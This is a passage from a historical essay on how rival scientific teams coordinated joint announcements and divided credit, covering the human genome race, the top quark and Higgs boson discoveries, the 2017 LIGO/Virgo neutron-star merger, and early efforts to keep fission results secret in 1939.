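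Both teams measured their progress by coverage, the average number of times they had read each letter of the genome. Because the fragments are random, some letters are read many times and others never. In an idealised calculation, the tenfold coverage Celera had promised misses about one letter in 20,000, while fivefold coverage misses about one in 150.

In January 2000 Celera announced that its own data and the public project's together covered 90 per cent of the genome. Sulston explains that most of that figure was a theoretical calculation from 1.75-fold coverage, which was too thin for anyone to assemble. The public project had read about half the genome at fourfold coverage, which was enough to be useful. Many reporters still concluded that Celera was far ahead. In the same announcement Celera said that it would stop at about fourfold coverage and rely on public data for the rest.

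### Talks that failed

In December 1998, leaders of the public project had already blocked one plan to work with Celera. Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, saw a draft agreement that winter and thought all the advantages would go to Celera. The draft was vague about whether other scientists would have unrestricted access to the data, and both sides were to avoid "inappropriately adversarial comments" about each other's work. Sulston advised the Wellcome Trust, the charity that funded the centre, to stay out of any such agreement, whatever the Americans did.

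In the autumn of 1999 Sulston discovered that Lander had been talking to Celera for months. Lander thought the public fighting was damaging and hoped to make Celera's data public. According to Sulston, Lander also saw a deal as the only way to stop people from declaring Venter the clear winner. Lander drafted a plan for the two sides to merge their data in 2000 and publish together by the end of that year, with the complete sequence free to everyone. They arranged a conference call but cancelled it, apparently because Venter would not take part if Sulston did.

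The two sides finally met on 29 December 1999. Francis Collins, who led the public project from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), came with three colleagues, and Venter came with White and two others. Celera wanted to control the joint database and stop other companies from reselling its contents for three to five years. Collins would consider a year at most. Celera also wanted the public project to stop releasing data once the two sides together had enough for a complete draft, and it refused to promise that a paper using both sides' data would have authors from both. Sulston was not in the room and relied on Waterston, who felt that White "just took a hard line". But Celera repeated in public that it needed protection against resale, so the central disagreement is not in doubt.

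Collins spent two months trying to reach Venter again, hoping at least for simultaneous publication. On 28 February 2000 the public side's four negotiators sent Venter a confidential letter that listed the two sides' differences and set a deadline of 6 March. The Wellcome Trust gave it to the press the weekend before the deadline. The leak made the public side look as if it had broken faith, though Sulston had assumed that everyone would blame Celera once they saw its terms. Venter called the leak "a low-life thing to do". On BBC radio, Sulston described Celera's resale of public data as "a sort of con-job".

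By then the argument was also affecting share prices. Celera had just raised almost $1 billion by selling shares at $225 each, and biotechnology stocks fell when the talks collapsed. In April Celera announced that it had finished sequencing its first human genome, and its shares jumped. Collins told a meeting in Vancouver that nobody could truthfully claim a finished sequence for at least two years, and the shares dropped again. His department then said he had not criticized Celera, and he stopped commenting on the company in public. Sulston could still speak freely because his funding came from a British charity.

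### Beer and pizza

The White House wanted Celera and the public project to stop quarrelling. According to Sulston, President Clinton sent his science adviser, Neal Lane, a note that read "Fix it…make these guys work together". Sulston suspected an electoral motive, because many Republicans backed Celera, many Democrats backed the public project, and Vice-President Gore was running for president.

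Collins and Venter remember the start of the final talks differently. Venter told WHYY that Clinton had sent word through a mutual friend, while Collins said the talks were his own idea. At a White House (2000) press briefing on the day of the announcement, Collins said he had telephoned Ari Patrinos in late April and asked, "can we try this". His statement then is better evidence than a 25-year-old memory, though he may well have called because he knew what the president wanted.

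Patrinos ran the genome programme at the US Department of Energy, which paid for part of the public project. He formally belonged to the public side, but both men trusted him. They met at his house on 7 May over beer and pizza, and three more times before the announcement, with nobody else present. *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020), an editorial in *Nature*, quotes Patrinos's later remark that it was "amazing how quickly the ice melted". The editorial names Lander as the other principal broker. He was not at these meetings, so his part was probably the earlier contact with Celera, from which each side had at least learned what the other would refuse.

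*Nature* reported at the time that the rivals would make a joint announcement, publish simultaneously but separately, hold a joint scientific meeting afterwards, and keep lines of communication open. These terms did not require either side to change how it released data, which is probably why the talks succeeded where those of December had failed. Lander's plan had tried to divide the genome itself, while Patrinos's guests only had to share the date and the credit. White House aides were told to say "cooperation" or "coordination" but never "collaboration", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome*.

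The two leaders had already shown they could be civil in public. After the March collapse, they shook hands at a conference on cancer genetics and gave an impromptu briefing, where Venter said there was "no reason for there to be wars", as Progress Educational Trust reported. Persuading their own teams was harder. Venter told WHYY that his closest advisers disliked the deal and that some senior scientists had urged him to humiliate Collins and the NIH. Collins admitted that he had acted without consulting his colleagues, and told Sulston that Venter would not have negotiated without secrecy.

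David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, working for the public project, recalled a conference call on 9 May in which Collins announced the deal and the date of the White House event. He summed up his colleagues' reaction as "Francis, you did what?!" The date is hard to believe, since the first of the four meetings was only two days earlier, and Sulston remembers hearing nothing until early June. On either account, more than a thousand scientists, like Wallace in 1858, learned that they had tied only after two people had agreed to it.

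Unlike the cold fusion pact, which had no broker, this one held, partly because Patrinos kept the two sides talking and partly because the White House's involvement made it hard for either Collins or Venter to withdraw. The public project also depended on the federal government for much of its money.

### What the teams had finished by 26 June

On 26 June 2000, Clinton in Washington and Prime Minister Tony Blair, by video link from London, celebrated the completion of the "first survey of the entire human genome". Sulston says officials picked the date because both leaders happened to be free.

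The public project had aimed to have 90 per cent of the genome in draft. In his speech that morning, published by the White House (2000), Collins said that it had mapped 97 per cent and sequenced 85 per cent. Strivens (2000) reports in *Life Will Never Be the Same* that scientists had already heard the 85 per cent figure at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor in May. Celera had 4.6-fold coverage, less than half of what it had promised, and had used the public project's data to make up some of the difference.

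Each side had only just joined its fragments into something like a whole. Jim Kent, a PhD student working with Haussler, wrote the public project's assembly program in about four weeks, icing his wrists between sessions. It first ran successfully four days before the ceremony, according to Sulston's *In the Open* (2002). Venter told WHYY in 2025 that Kent had not done the work until after the announcement, but Kent denies this, and Sulston's much earlier account supports Kent. Celera's computers completed their first assembly on 23 June, according to Travis's *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*, though WHYY gives the date as 25 June.

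Philip Green, a geneticist at the University of Washington, told Travis that the chosen finishing point was "wholly arbitrary". Scientists had agreed that a complete sequence should have few or no gaps and no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and neither team met that standard. Sulston said bluntly of the public project's part, "Yes, we were just a bunch of phonies!" A journal's *Editorial* (2000) that September admitted that it was hard to tell what a "draft" sequence represented.

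That criticism is a little harsh, because anyone who listened closely could tell that the sequence was unfinished. Collins spoke of a "first draft" and told reporters that the remaining work would take most of the next two years, and Venter spoke of a "first assembly". But a ceremony with a president and a prime minister suggests that the work is finished, even when the speakers say it isn't.

It is also unclear whether the teams were level. Travis thought that one competitor had "a clear lead", while Sulston believed that the public project was ahead. Nobody outside Celera and its subscribers had seen its data, so no independent expert could have compared the two before the president declared a draw. The tie still brought Celera recognition. In October the American Society of Human Genetics split an award for sequencing the genome between the two teams, although Celera had not yet published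 its sequence. When Jane Rogers of the Sanger Centre asked Collins whether this was unethical, he told her that "there are no ethics in this".

### Whether the tie reduced haste

The agreement made the work more hurried in June but less hurried in the months that followed. Before it, the public project had planned to keep any June announcement low-key and celebrate when it published its scientific paper, which it expected to do in September. Afterwards, it had about six weeks to assemble a genome for a televised announcement, on a date politicians had set before the work was finished.

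But June would have been tense even without a deal. Venter had said in April that Celera would assemble its sequence within six weeks, and the company was widely expected to announce a complete genome early in the summer. The public project would then have had to rush out a rival claim or let Celera announce alone. The extra pressure probably fell more on a few programmers in Santa Cruz than on the project as a whole.

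The benefit came later, once both sides had promised to publish together and neither could win by getting into print first. The September target slipped to February, which left time for work that teams racing to publish in the summer of 2000 would have had little patience for. Collins wanted papers that would "stand the test of time", and Lander gathered an international group to work out what the sequence revealed about genes and chromosomes. Green, who refereed the public project's paper for *Nature*, sent back fourteen closely typed pages of comments, and the team spent Christmas dealing with them.

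The tie came too late to undo changes the race had already caused, including the decision to produce a draft first and the concentration of money in a few centres. Blair thanked Venter for helping to speed up the achievement, but Sulston argues that the race made little or no difference to the date of the finished sequence. The Sanger Centre had had money since 1996 to finish a sixth of the genome by 2002 and was on schedule, and its friendly rivals inside the project would have kept pace. However, Sulston had a strong motive to play down Celera's contribution, and the project moved its final deadline from 2005 to 2003 only after Celera appeared. The race almost certainly produced a usable draft sooner, and perhaps the finished sequence too.

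### One date, two journals

Both sides had at first expected to publish in *Science*. Like *Nature*, it required anyone publishing a genome to put the sequence in a public database, where others could download, analyse and even resell it. Celera refused, and negotiated an exception under which *Science* readers would get the data from the company's own website.

At the end of November 2000 the public scientists still did not know Celera's terms for access to its sequence, and they saw them only shortly before submitting their own paper. Academic scientists could download a million letters a week if they promised not to redistribute them. To get more, they needed a signed guarantee from a senior member of their institution. Companies had to pay. *Science* argued that it had to respect a company's investment, and that a website open to scientists counted as a public database. Its critics included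 Harold Varmus, a former director of the NIH, and the heads of the scientific academies in Britain and the United States. Sulston objected mainly that biologists looking for genes need to search all the data at once, and that they could not combine Celera's sequence with anyone else's if they could not redistribute it.

Sulston wanted to move to *Nature* at once. The American leaders were also unhappy, but they hesitated to criticise an American company and insisted on seeing the exact wording. Once they had seen it, Lander told *Science* that the consortium was taking its paper elsewhere, and the consortium submitted to *Nature* on 7 December. The rivals disagreed too strongly about data to publish in the same journal, but they kept their promise to publish in the same week.

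The two sides also nearly fell out over when to publish. Sulston was furious about a three-week delay that would have put publication after the annual meeting of the association that owns *Science*. Venter was helping to organise a symposium there, and the public scientists would have had to attend without revealing their findings. The two journals agreed instead to hold a joint press conference before the meeting, on Monday 12 February 2001, with an embargo until then.

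Shortly before the announcement, the teams exchanged papers, and the public scientists first saw how Celera had assembled its sequence. Lander and Sulston's group told journalists under embargo that Celera's method had not worked as claimed. One reporter taped Lander's briefing and gave the recording to Venter. On Saturday evening the *Observer*, a British newspaper, put an interview with Venter online that revealed how few genes the teams had found, and *Science* and then *Nature* released their papers early. The *Observer*'s reporter said Venter knew the newspaper did not consider itself bound by the embargo. Celera denied this. The embargo broke about a day and a half early, but this did little harm to either team's credit because both papers were ready and came out together.

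### How much Celera owed to its rival

Clinton had promised that scientists from both sides would compare their results at a conference, but the comparison they are remembered for was an unfriendly one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In March 2002, Waterston, Lander and Sulston argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera's paper contained neither a meaningful test of whole-genome shotgun sequencing nor an independent sequence of the genome.

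They pointed out that Celera had never published an assembly made from its own data alone. The company had cut the public project's sequence into artificial fragments of 550 letters, which it called "faux reads", and mixed them with its own data. Each faux read overlapped the next by exactly half its length. Real fragments fall at random and leave gaps, but the regular overlaps between faux reads preserved the order of the public sequence.

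To test how much this mattered, Waterston and colleagues cut the finished sequence of chromosome 22 into faux reads in the same way, with twofold coverage, and used a computer to reassemble them. Half of the result lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random fragments at the same coverage, the figure was about 2,000 letters, and with random fragments at fivefold coverage, close to what Celera had collected, it was 11,000.

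Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera the following month in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They had shredded 677,708 pieces of public sequence, not the public project's finished assembly, and most of those pieces were rough drafts containing errors. Software that tolerates errors has more trouble with repeats, especially across a whole genome rather than one small chromosome. When they reran the test with all the public data and allowed for imperfect matches, half of the result lay in stretches of at least 6,800 letters, not 421,000. They argued that the long-range order came from Celera's own data, which included millions of pairs of reads from opposite ends of the same piece of DNA, each showing roughly how far apart two fragments belonged.

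The reply is convincing on the narrow point, because Celera's computers evidently did not just reassemble the public sequence. It is less convincing as evidence that Celera's result was independent. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of their two published assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the method. Celera had also used the public project's maps to place its pieces on the chromosomes, and had based its biological findings on the assembly that relied more openly on the public data. Green wrote a commentary supporting Waterston and colleagues, but he was hardly neutral, having opposed whole-genome shotgun sequencing of human DNA since 1997.

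The two sides exchanged another round of papers in 2003. In 2004, Celera scientists published an assembly made from the company's own reads, and about 97 per cent of it matched the order and direction of the public project's nearly finished sequence. Another comparison that year found that the shotgun method tended to lose long stretches of DNA that occur in more than one place. Celera's data could evidently support a good draft without the faux reads, but the company had not published such a draft in 2001. The two genome papers, like the three DNA papers of 1953, confirmed each other less than their simultaneous publication suggested.

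### Statecraft or staging

A 2020 editorial in *Nature* calls the truce "deft statecraft". Myers and colleagues say it was meant to reduce "negative rhetoric" and show that both teams were working for the public good. By that standard it worked fairly well for a few months. Sulston, who had disliked almost everything about the arrangement, remembered thinking on the day that it "really had worked", because people had begun to talk about what the genome meant instead of who was winning. *Human Genome Project Milestones Celebrated at White House* (Human Genome News, 2000) credits the meetings at Patrinos's house with both the joint announcement and the agreement to publish together, and both sides kept both promises.

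The truce was much less successful as a statement about science. It gave equal credit to a team whose data anyone could inspect and a team whose data almost nobody had seen, and it discouraged the people best able to explain the difference from doing so. Collins had cancelled a talk at Columbia University that June to avoid discussing Celera's claims, while Gene Myers of Celera spoke there and, according to Sulston, convinced most of the audience that the company had succeeded. Rivals are often the most careful readers of each other's work, and an agreement to be polite removes that check when public attention is greatest.

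Maynard Olson, a geneticist who had opposed the draft strategy, wrote in *Nature* in 2001 that each new press conference sapped the morale of the people who had to do what the newspapers said was already done. The public project still declared the sequence complete in April 2003 and described it in *Nature* in October 2004. It had only 341 gaps and was much more accurate than the old standard required.

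The public scientists cared most about keeping the genome free, and they achieved this by releasing their data every day, before, during and after the talks. The truce had little to do with it. The daily releases also made Celera's data less valuable to subscribers each time the public project improved its free version. In 2005 Celera gave up its subscription business and put its human sequence in the public databases.

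## Physics collaborations that set the rules in advance, 1995 to 2017

Particle physicists tried a more orderly way to arrange a tie before the genome truce, which was a late deal between a public project and a company that could not agree about data. In the mid-1990s the director of Fermilab, a national laboratory near Chicago, set the terms about a year before either of his two competing teams had a discovery to announce.

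### A week's grace for the top quark

The teams, CDF and D0, were searching for the top quark, the last undiscovered member of the particle family that includes the building blocks of protons and neutrons. Each had more than 400 physicists and its own detector on the Tevatron, a ring in which protons collided with antiprotons. John Peoples, the director, ruled that when one team brought him a discovery paper, the other would have a week to finish its own, and both would then submit together. In *The Search for the Top Quark* (2026), Paul Grannis, who co-led D0, traces the idea to 1973, when a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, waited a couple of weeks for a rival group to finish measuring the same effect.

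CDF handed in its paper on 17 February 1995. D0 had a draft ready and spent a few more days on final cross-checks. On 24 February, at exactly 11 a.m. according to Fermilab, both teams submitted their papers to *Physical Review Letters*, which printed them consecutively.

Grannis believes that the rule greatly reduced the fear of being scooped and led to more thorough checking. He was a leader of D0, the younger experiment, which finished second, so he had good reason to like the rule, but D0's use of the week supports his view. The teams still didn't relax. D0 hid its analysis files in another group's directory under the name CUCKOO, and one team's leader had an assistant telephone the other team's assistant to find out whether anyone was drafting a paper. Someone on one of the teams, which Grannis does not name, suggested more work on a discrepancy and was told there was no time because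 the other side was about to go public. The rule gave a team only a week to catch up, so a team that might be further behind still had to hurry.

News of the top quark discovery leaked shortly before the public announcement on 2 March. A *Los Angeles Times* reporter had asked a Fermilab physicist to explain statistical evidence in connection with the O. J. Simpson trial, and the physicist used the top quark as his example. Both papers were already with the journal, so the leak could not give either team priority. The American Physical Society rejected a proposal to give its particle physics prize to both teams, because at the time no more than three people could share it. In 2019 the European Physical Society honoured the two collaborations together.

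### Why CERN wanted two detectors

CERN faced a similar contest in 2012, with more people and far more publicity. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, each with a few thousand members, were using its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring in which protons collide with protons, to look for the Higgs boson. Theorists had predicted this particle in 1964 as part of their explanation of how other particles get their mass.

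A single detector can give wrong results that more data will not correct. As Boos, Brandt and colleagues recount in *The Top Quark* (2015), an earlier CERN experiment, UA1, reported in 1984 that it had probably seen the top quark. It had recorded six promising collisions when it expected fewer than one from other causes. The team had underestimated those other causes, and the top quark turned out to be more than four times as heavy as the particle UA1 reported.

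The ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN have different magnets and ways of measuring particles, so the same instrumental fault is unlikely to affect both. Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle* explains that scientists designed the two experiments partly to verify each other's conclusions, and that each team therefore had to keep its data to itself. However, both teams used the same beams and much the same theory, so a mistake in either could have misled them both.

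### Sigmas and blinding

A Higgs boson breaks up almost at once, so a detector records only the particles it leaves behind, such as two photons, or four electrons or muons. Ordinary collisions can leave similar particles. Physicists calculate the mass of the particle that could have produced each set, then look for a mass at which there are more events than ordinary collisions alone would produce. This excess appears as a bump on a graph.

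Physicists use sigmas, or standard deviations, to measure how far a bump exceeds normal random variation. Background alone would produce a bump of at least 3 sigma about once in 740 tries, and one of at least 5 sigma about once in 3.5 million. By convention, 3 sigma counts as evidence and 5 sigma as a discovery, according to CERN's *ATLAS and CMS submit Higgs-search papers*. Grannis thinks the convention grew out of the top quark papers, although they reached only 4.8 and 4.6 sigma. A sigma value is not the probability that a particle exists, and it does not account for unnoticed errors.

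On 13 December 2011, ATLAS and CMS presented their progress at a CERN seminar. Both had hints of a particle with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), roughly 133 times that of a proton. The local significance was between 2.6 and 3.6 sigma, which means that the chance of random fluctuations producing so large a bump at that particular mass was between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 6,000. The chance of a misleading bump somewhere in the whole range of masses the teams had searched was considerably higher.

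The LHC restarted in spring 2012 at a higher energy. Physicists often blind an analysis, which means they choose their methods and selection rules before they look at the data where the signal should be. Otherwise they might unintentionally keep adjusting the rules until a bump grew. Once they unblind the analysis by looking at that data, they are not supposed to change the rules.

CMS unblinded its new data in mid-June and found a 4 sigma signal in pairs of photons and a 3 sigma signal in the four-particle events. Independent signals at the same mass combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so together these made about 5 sigma. ATLAS had been seeing an excess of photon pairs at the same mass as in 2011, but it saw nothing in the four-particle events until its first candidates appeared that month.

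### Three people with the whole picture

Fabiola Gianotti, who led ATLAS, and Joe Incandela, who led CMS, write in a joint account for CERN that they had agreed not to approach the Director-General, Rolf Heuer, until they saw a signal in both kinds of event. They went to see him in June. From then on, the two spokespersons told each other their results almost daily, but neither passed the other's results on to their own team. Only they and Heuer knew what both experiments had found.

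This information barrier protected the joint announcement, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell when it would gain by announcing alone. If CMS's members had learned in mid-June that ATLAS was still short of four-particle events, some of them might have pressed to announce at once. The spokespersons could see that both teams were close enough to share a date, whereas the public genome scientists had never been able to see Celera's progress in this way.

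The barrier also kept the two results independent enough to confirm each other. A large analysis involves many small decisions, such as how to calibrate the energy of a photon or which collisions to discard as faulty. A physicist who knew the rival team's answer might keep looking for mistakes only until the two answers matched. Gianotti and Incandela give this as one of their reasons, along with confidentiality and keeping emotions out of the work. ATLAS eventually published a mass of 126.0 GeV and CMS published 125.3 GeV, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV. The difference is about what would be expected between two independent measurements of the same particle.

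The separation was not complete. The December seminar had been public, so by 2012 each team knew where the other had seen its hint. That made the two results slightly less independent, but it strengthened the statistics, because a new bump at a mass physicists have named beforehand is much less likely to be an accident than one that appears anywhere in a wide range. The spokespersons also knew the other side's results while still leading their own teams. They could have influenced the work with a casual remark about what to check again, so the separation depended on their discretion.

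Accounts differ on how well everyone else kept the secret. Gianotti and Incandela were impressed by how far people respected confidentiality, even inside CERN. Symmetry writes that in the last few days, physicists from the two teams met too often for the results to stay strictly confidential. When Gianotti showed ATLAS its result in late June, she joked that members should not let CMS see them looking happy. Rumours at that stage could do little harm to either analysis, because the main results were in and the remaining work was mostly checking.

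### Why the Higgs tie held

Both teams got their collisions from the same accelerator and had collected about the same amount of data by the summer, so neither could get far ahead by working longer hours or buying more machines, as Celera had. The Tevatron, the only other collider that had come close to finding the Higgs boson, had shut down the previous September, so there was no third team to disrupt the arrangement.

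CERN also chose where the teams would present their results. Its Council, through which the member states govern the laboratory, met in the week of 18 June and decided that the teams should give any updates at CERN. The teams had planned to give them in Melbourne, where the year's main particle physics conference was about to open. The decision ruled out a separate announcement there by one team.

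CERN chose 4 July because it was the last day on which Gianotti and Incandela could speak in Geneva and still reach Melbourne for the main sessions of the conference. Because the conference schedule determined the date, nobody had to bargain over it, and a team that wanted another month could not have got it. The deadline also led to a hectic fortnight in which people worked around the clock, checked results until a few days before the seminar, and finished their slides minutes before it began.

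The size of the teams probably helped too. A physicist who was one of thousands of authors had much less to gain from finishing first than Watson or Ting did. Both teams would also need CERN for many years to come, whereas the cold fusion rivals had no shared host laboratory.

On 4 July, Incandela and then Gianotti presented signals of about 5 sigma, and Heuer told the audience, "I think we have it." Pohl reports in *New heavy boson discovered by the LHC experiments* that the teams refined their results and submitted papers simultaneously to *Physics Letters B* on 31 July. The journal published them next to each other, with ATLAS first. By then ATLAS had reached 5.9 sigma and CMS 5.0, although CMS had seemed to be ahead in mid-June. The winner of an open race might therefore have depended on which week somebody decided to stop and on luck with a handful of collisions.

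The 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics went to two theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs, so the committee did not have to divide credit between the experiments. The citation named both ATLAS and CMS as having confirmed the theorists' work. Six theorists had tied without planning to in 1964, when they published the main ideas in three papers within a few months. The American Physical Society divided a prize among all six in 2010. By 2013 Robert Brout, who had worked with Englert, was dead, and the Nobel committee passed over the three who had published last. If it had honoured the experiments, it would have had to choose at most three people from two teams of thousands.

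### Ninety-five agreements about one patch of sky

Astronomers had a harder problem, because they had to write rules for dozens of teams and an event that nobody could schedule. LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, and Virgo, a detector in Italy, pick up gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from violent events such as black hole collisions. A collision between two neutron stars, the very dense remnants of large stars, should also give off light. But LIGO and Virgo can trace a signal only to a patch of sky, which telescopes have to search before the light fades.

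In December 2013, nearly two years before the first detection of gravitational waves, LIGO and Virgo's *Open call for partnership for the EM identification and follow-up* (2013) invited astronomers with telescopes to sign up. Partners would receive confidential alerts and decide for themselves how to search. Within 12 hours of an observation, they had to tell all other partners where they had looked. The call compared the group to a "bubble" in which information could move freely.

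Each partner kept ownership of its own data. Partners signed an agreement, drafted by LIGO and Virgo, that placed any source they found through an alert under a strict embargo until the two detector teams had announced the event. The telescope papers could appear at the same time as the gravitational-wave paper or later. If the two sides wrote a joint paper, the LIGO and Virgo authors would be listed first.

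Under the call, every message between partners would also carry a time stamp, and all the messages would become public when the event did, so that everyone could see who had reported what first. A few trusted people could plant fake signals in the data without telling anyone else. This was mainly meant to test the analysts, but it also made leaking riskier, because a partner who gave away an alert might have been publicising a fake. These tests were planned only until the first confirmed detection, which came in 2015.

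*Prospects for Observing and Localizing Gravitational-Wave Transients* (2013, since updated), a review, counts 74 teams that signed on to the terms before the first observing run. *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy* (2019) reports that for the second run, which ended in August 2017, LIGO and Virgo had 95 agreements with groups from more than 20 countries, and that 88 of the groups had working facilities.

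### The race to find the light

Gravitational waves from a neutron-star collision reached Earth at 12:41 Universal Time on 17 August 2017. NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds later and sent an automatic notice 14 seconds after that. LIGO and Virgo alerted their partners within half an hour. About five hours after the waves arrived, they issued a map that narrowed the search to 31 square degrees, about 150 times the area of the full moon. Observers in Chile then had to wait for dusk, and that part of the sky would set soon afterwards.

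The first to find the source was 1M2H, a small group from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the Carnegie Observatories, using the one-metre Swope telescope. The group did not try to cover the whole area. It worked through a list of known galaxies at about the right distance, and in one of them, NGC 4993, it saw a bright point that had not been there before. Five other teams photographed the same point within the hour, before 1M2H told anyone. *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017), the paper that all the partners wrote together, gives these times:

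| Team | First image (UT) | Report to partners (UT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1M2H (Swope) | 23:33 | 01:05 |
| DLT40 | 23:50 | 01:41 |
| VISTA | 23:55 | 05:04 |
| MASTER | 23:59 | 05:38 |
| Dark Energy Camera | 00:05 | 01:15 |
| Las Cumbres | 00:15 | 04:07 |

1M2H was first both to photograph the new point of light and to report it, but the order of the other teams depends on which of the two is measured. The Dark Energy Camera team was fifth to take an image and second to report, while MASTER was fourth to take an image and last to report. Neither column shows when a person or a program first noticed the new point. The Dark Energy Camera team dates its own detection to 00:42, before 1M2H's report. But anyone who read that report knew where to look in images they already had, so it is hard to be sure how independent the later reports were. ATLAS and CMS had avoided this problem by not sharing their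 results with each other.

The astronomers could not have done the same without losing data. 1M2H took the first spectrum of the source, a measure of its brightness at each colour, about half an hour after first imaging it. Once the position was known, other teams could turn larger telescopes towards it. The early ultraviolet light faded within two days, and observers who had spent those days searching separately would have missed it. The agreements removed the race to publish, but teams still raced to find the source, and in this case that race did some good.

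### What leaked

The secret lasted about a day, until the astronomer J. Craig Wheeler tweeted on 18 August that LIGO had a new source with a visible counterpart. An hour later another astronomer, Peter Yoachim, named the galaxy. Wheeler later apologised and wrote that LIGO deserved to choose when to announce. The astrophysicist Peter Coles remarked in *LIGO, Leaks and NGC 4993* (2017) that the larger a collaboration is, the more likely somebody's excitement is to get the better of them.

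The telescopes' own records revealed more than the tweets did. Scientific American's *Rumors Swell over New Kind of Gravitational Wave Sighting*, published on 24 August, describes an automatic feed that showed the Hubble Space Telescope observing a neutron-star merger. The public log of Chandra, an X-ray observatory, listed a gravitational-wave detection as the reason for interrupting its schedule, and two observatories in Chile had also pointed at NGC 4993. The 2013 call allowed for the possibility that an observatory might publish where it was pointing and that outsiders might guess why, but it included a request that partners keep the details of the alert to themselves.

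The embargo therefore did little to hide the event, but it was fairly effective at stopping anyone from claiming it. The main papers came out together on 16 October. Anyone who published early would have risked losing future alerts, which only LIGO and Virgo could supply. The time stamps on reports may have mattered as much, since a team already on record had less to gain by publishing early.

### How the partners divided the credit

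Jennifer Ouellette's article on the merger, Alta's *Star Wars*, describes a clash between astronomers and LIGO's physicists in the two months before publication. The physicists were used to working in one large collaboration and checking for months, and LIGO had taken five months to announce its first detection. The astronomers worked in small competing groups and announced things quickly, and many saw no point in waiting when the rumours were already out. The October date was a compromise that left both sides short of time. David Reitze, LIGO's executive director, said that people became ill from overwork.

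The deadline also had some effect on the science. A LIGO member's blog post, *GW170817* (2018), describes the first estimates of the stars' properties as the best the team could do in the time available. The team published a fuller analysis the following year, using recalibrated data.

The worst arguments were about the joint paper, whose author list ran to 23 pages. One of the editors went home each evening convinced that the paper would have fallen apart by morning. The paper divided its contributors into two tiers, with six groups named as "the discoverers" in the first and those who had made later observations in the second. According to Reitze, many people in the second tier thought they belonged in the first. The paper's list of collaborations put the optical teams in the order of their time-stamped reports, but the time stamps could not settle whether a team that reported four hours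 late had discovered the source or merely confirmed it.

The teams still claimed priority despite the common date. Carnegie titled its press release "We Saw It First!" UC Santa Cruz credited the first image to "Foley's team", named for its own astronomer Ryan Foley. Julie McEnery, a Fermi scientist, pointed out that people knew about the gamma rays before the gravitational waves, although the waves had arrived first. These claims can all be true because the agreements set one date for many different discoveries.

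Tony Piro, a Carnegie astronomer, thought the partners had lacked a mediator whom both communities trusted. LIGO had no real representative of the astronomers to deal with, so different groups pressed it to do different things. David Shoemaker, LIGO's spokesperson, admitted that he had listened too much to certain people at the start and had caused a lot of ill will. At CERN, Heuer ran the laboratory that both teams used. LIGO and Virgo, by contrast, wrote the rules, ran the alerts and came first in the author list, so they were poorly placed to judge disputes about credit.

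The 2013 call had promised to open the alerts to everyone after four published detections. In April 2019, at the start of the next observing run, LIGO and Virgo began announcing likely signals to the public within minutes, as Burtnyk (2019) reports in *First Public Gravitational Wave Alert Issued!*. Benjamin Shappee, one of the astronomers who found the source in 2017, had argued for more openness. He told Alta that he had "been burned multiple times" by sharing information, but that sharing led to faster detections and better data.

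## Dangerous results found by rival teams, 1939 to 2018

In 2017, astronomers kept quiet for two months so that everyone could publish together. Other rivals have considered keeping quiet because their result might help somebody build a weapon or break into computers. Withholding such a result works only if every rival does it. An arrangement that preserves the credit of everyone who waits should remove the fear of being scooped, but that may not be enough to make people wait, and an early attempt failed.

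### A telegram to Paris

The physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles thrown out by one atomic nucleus break up the next. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and the secrecy alien to science. In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process they called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible after all, and perhaps a bomb.

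By then Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi was studying fission at Columbia University. When Szilard asked him to keep the work secret, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he suspected of working on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that physicists should perhaps take steps to prevent publication, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on any. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable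 came, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. He also expected Joliot to agree eventually to withhold his results, since Columbia could read them without revealing its own.

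At the end of March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them until it was safe. Weart explains that submitting the papers would certify who had made each discovery first. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts.

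The plan came close to working. Two prominent British physicists promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret but agreed to try. Several American laboratories joined, as did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*.

### Why Joliot published

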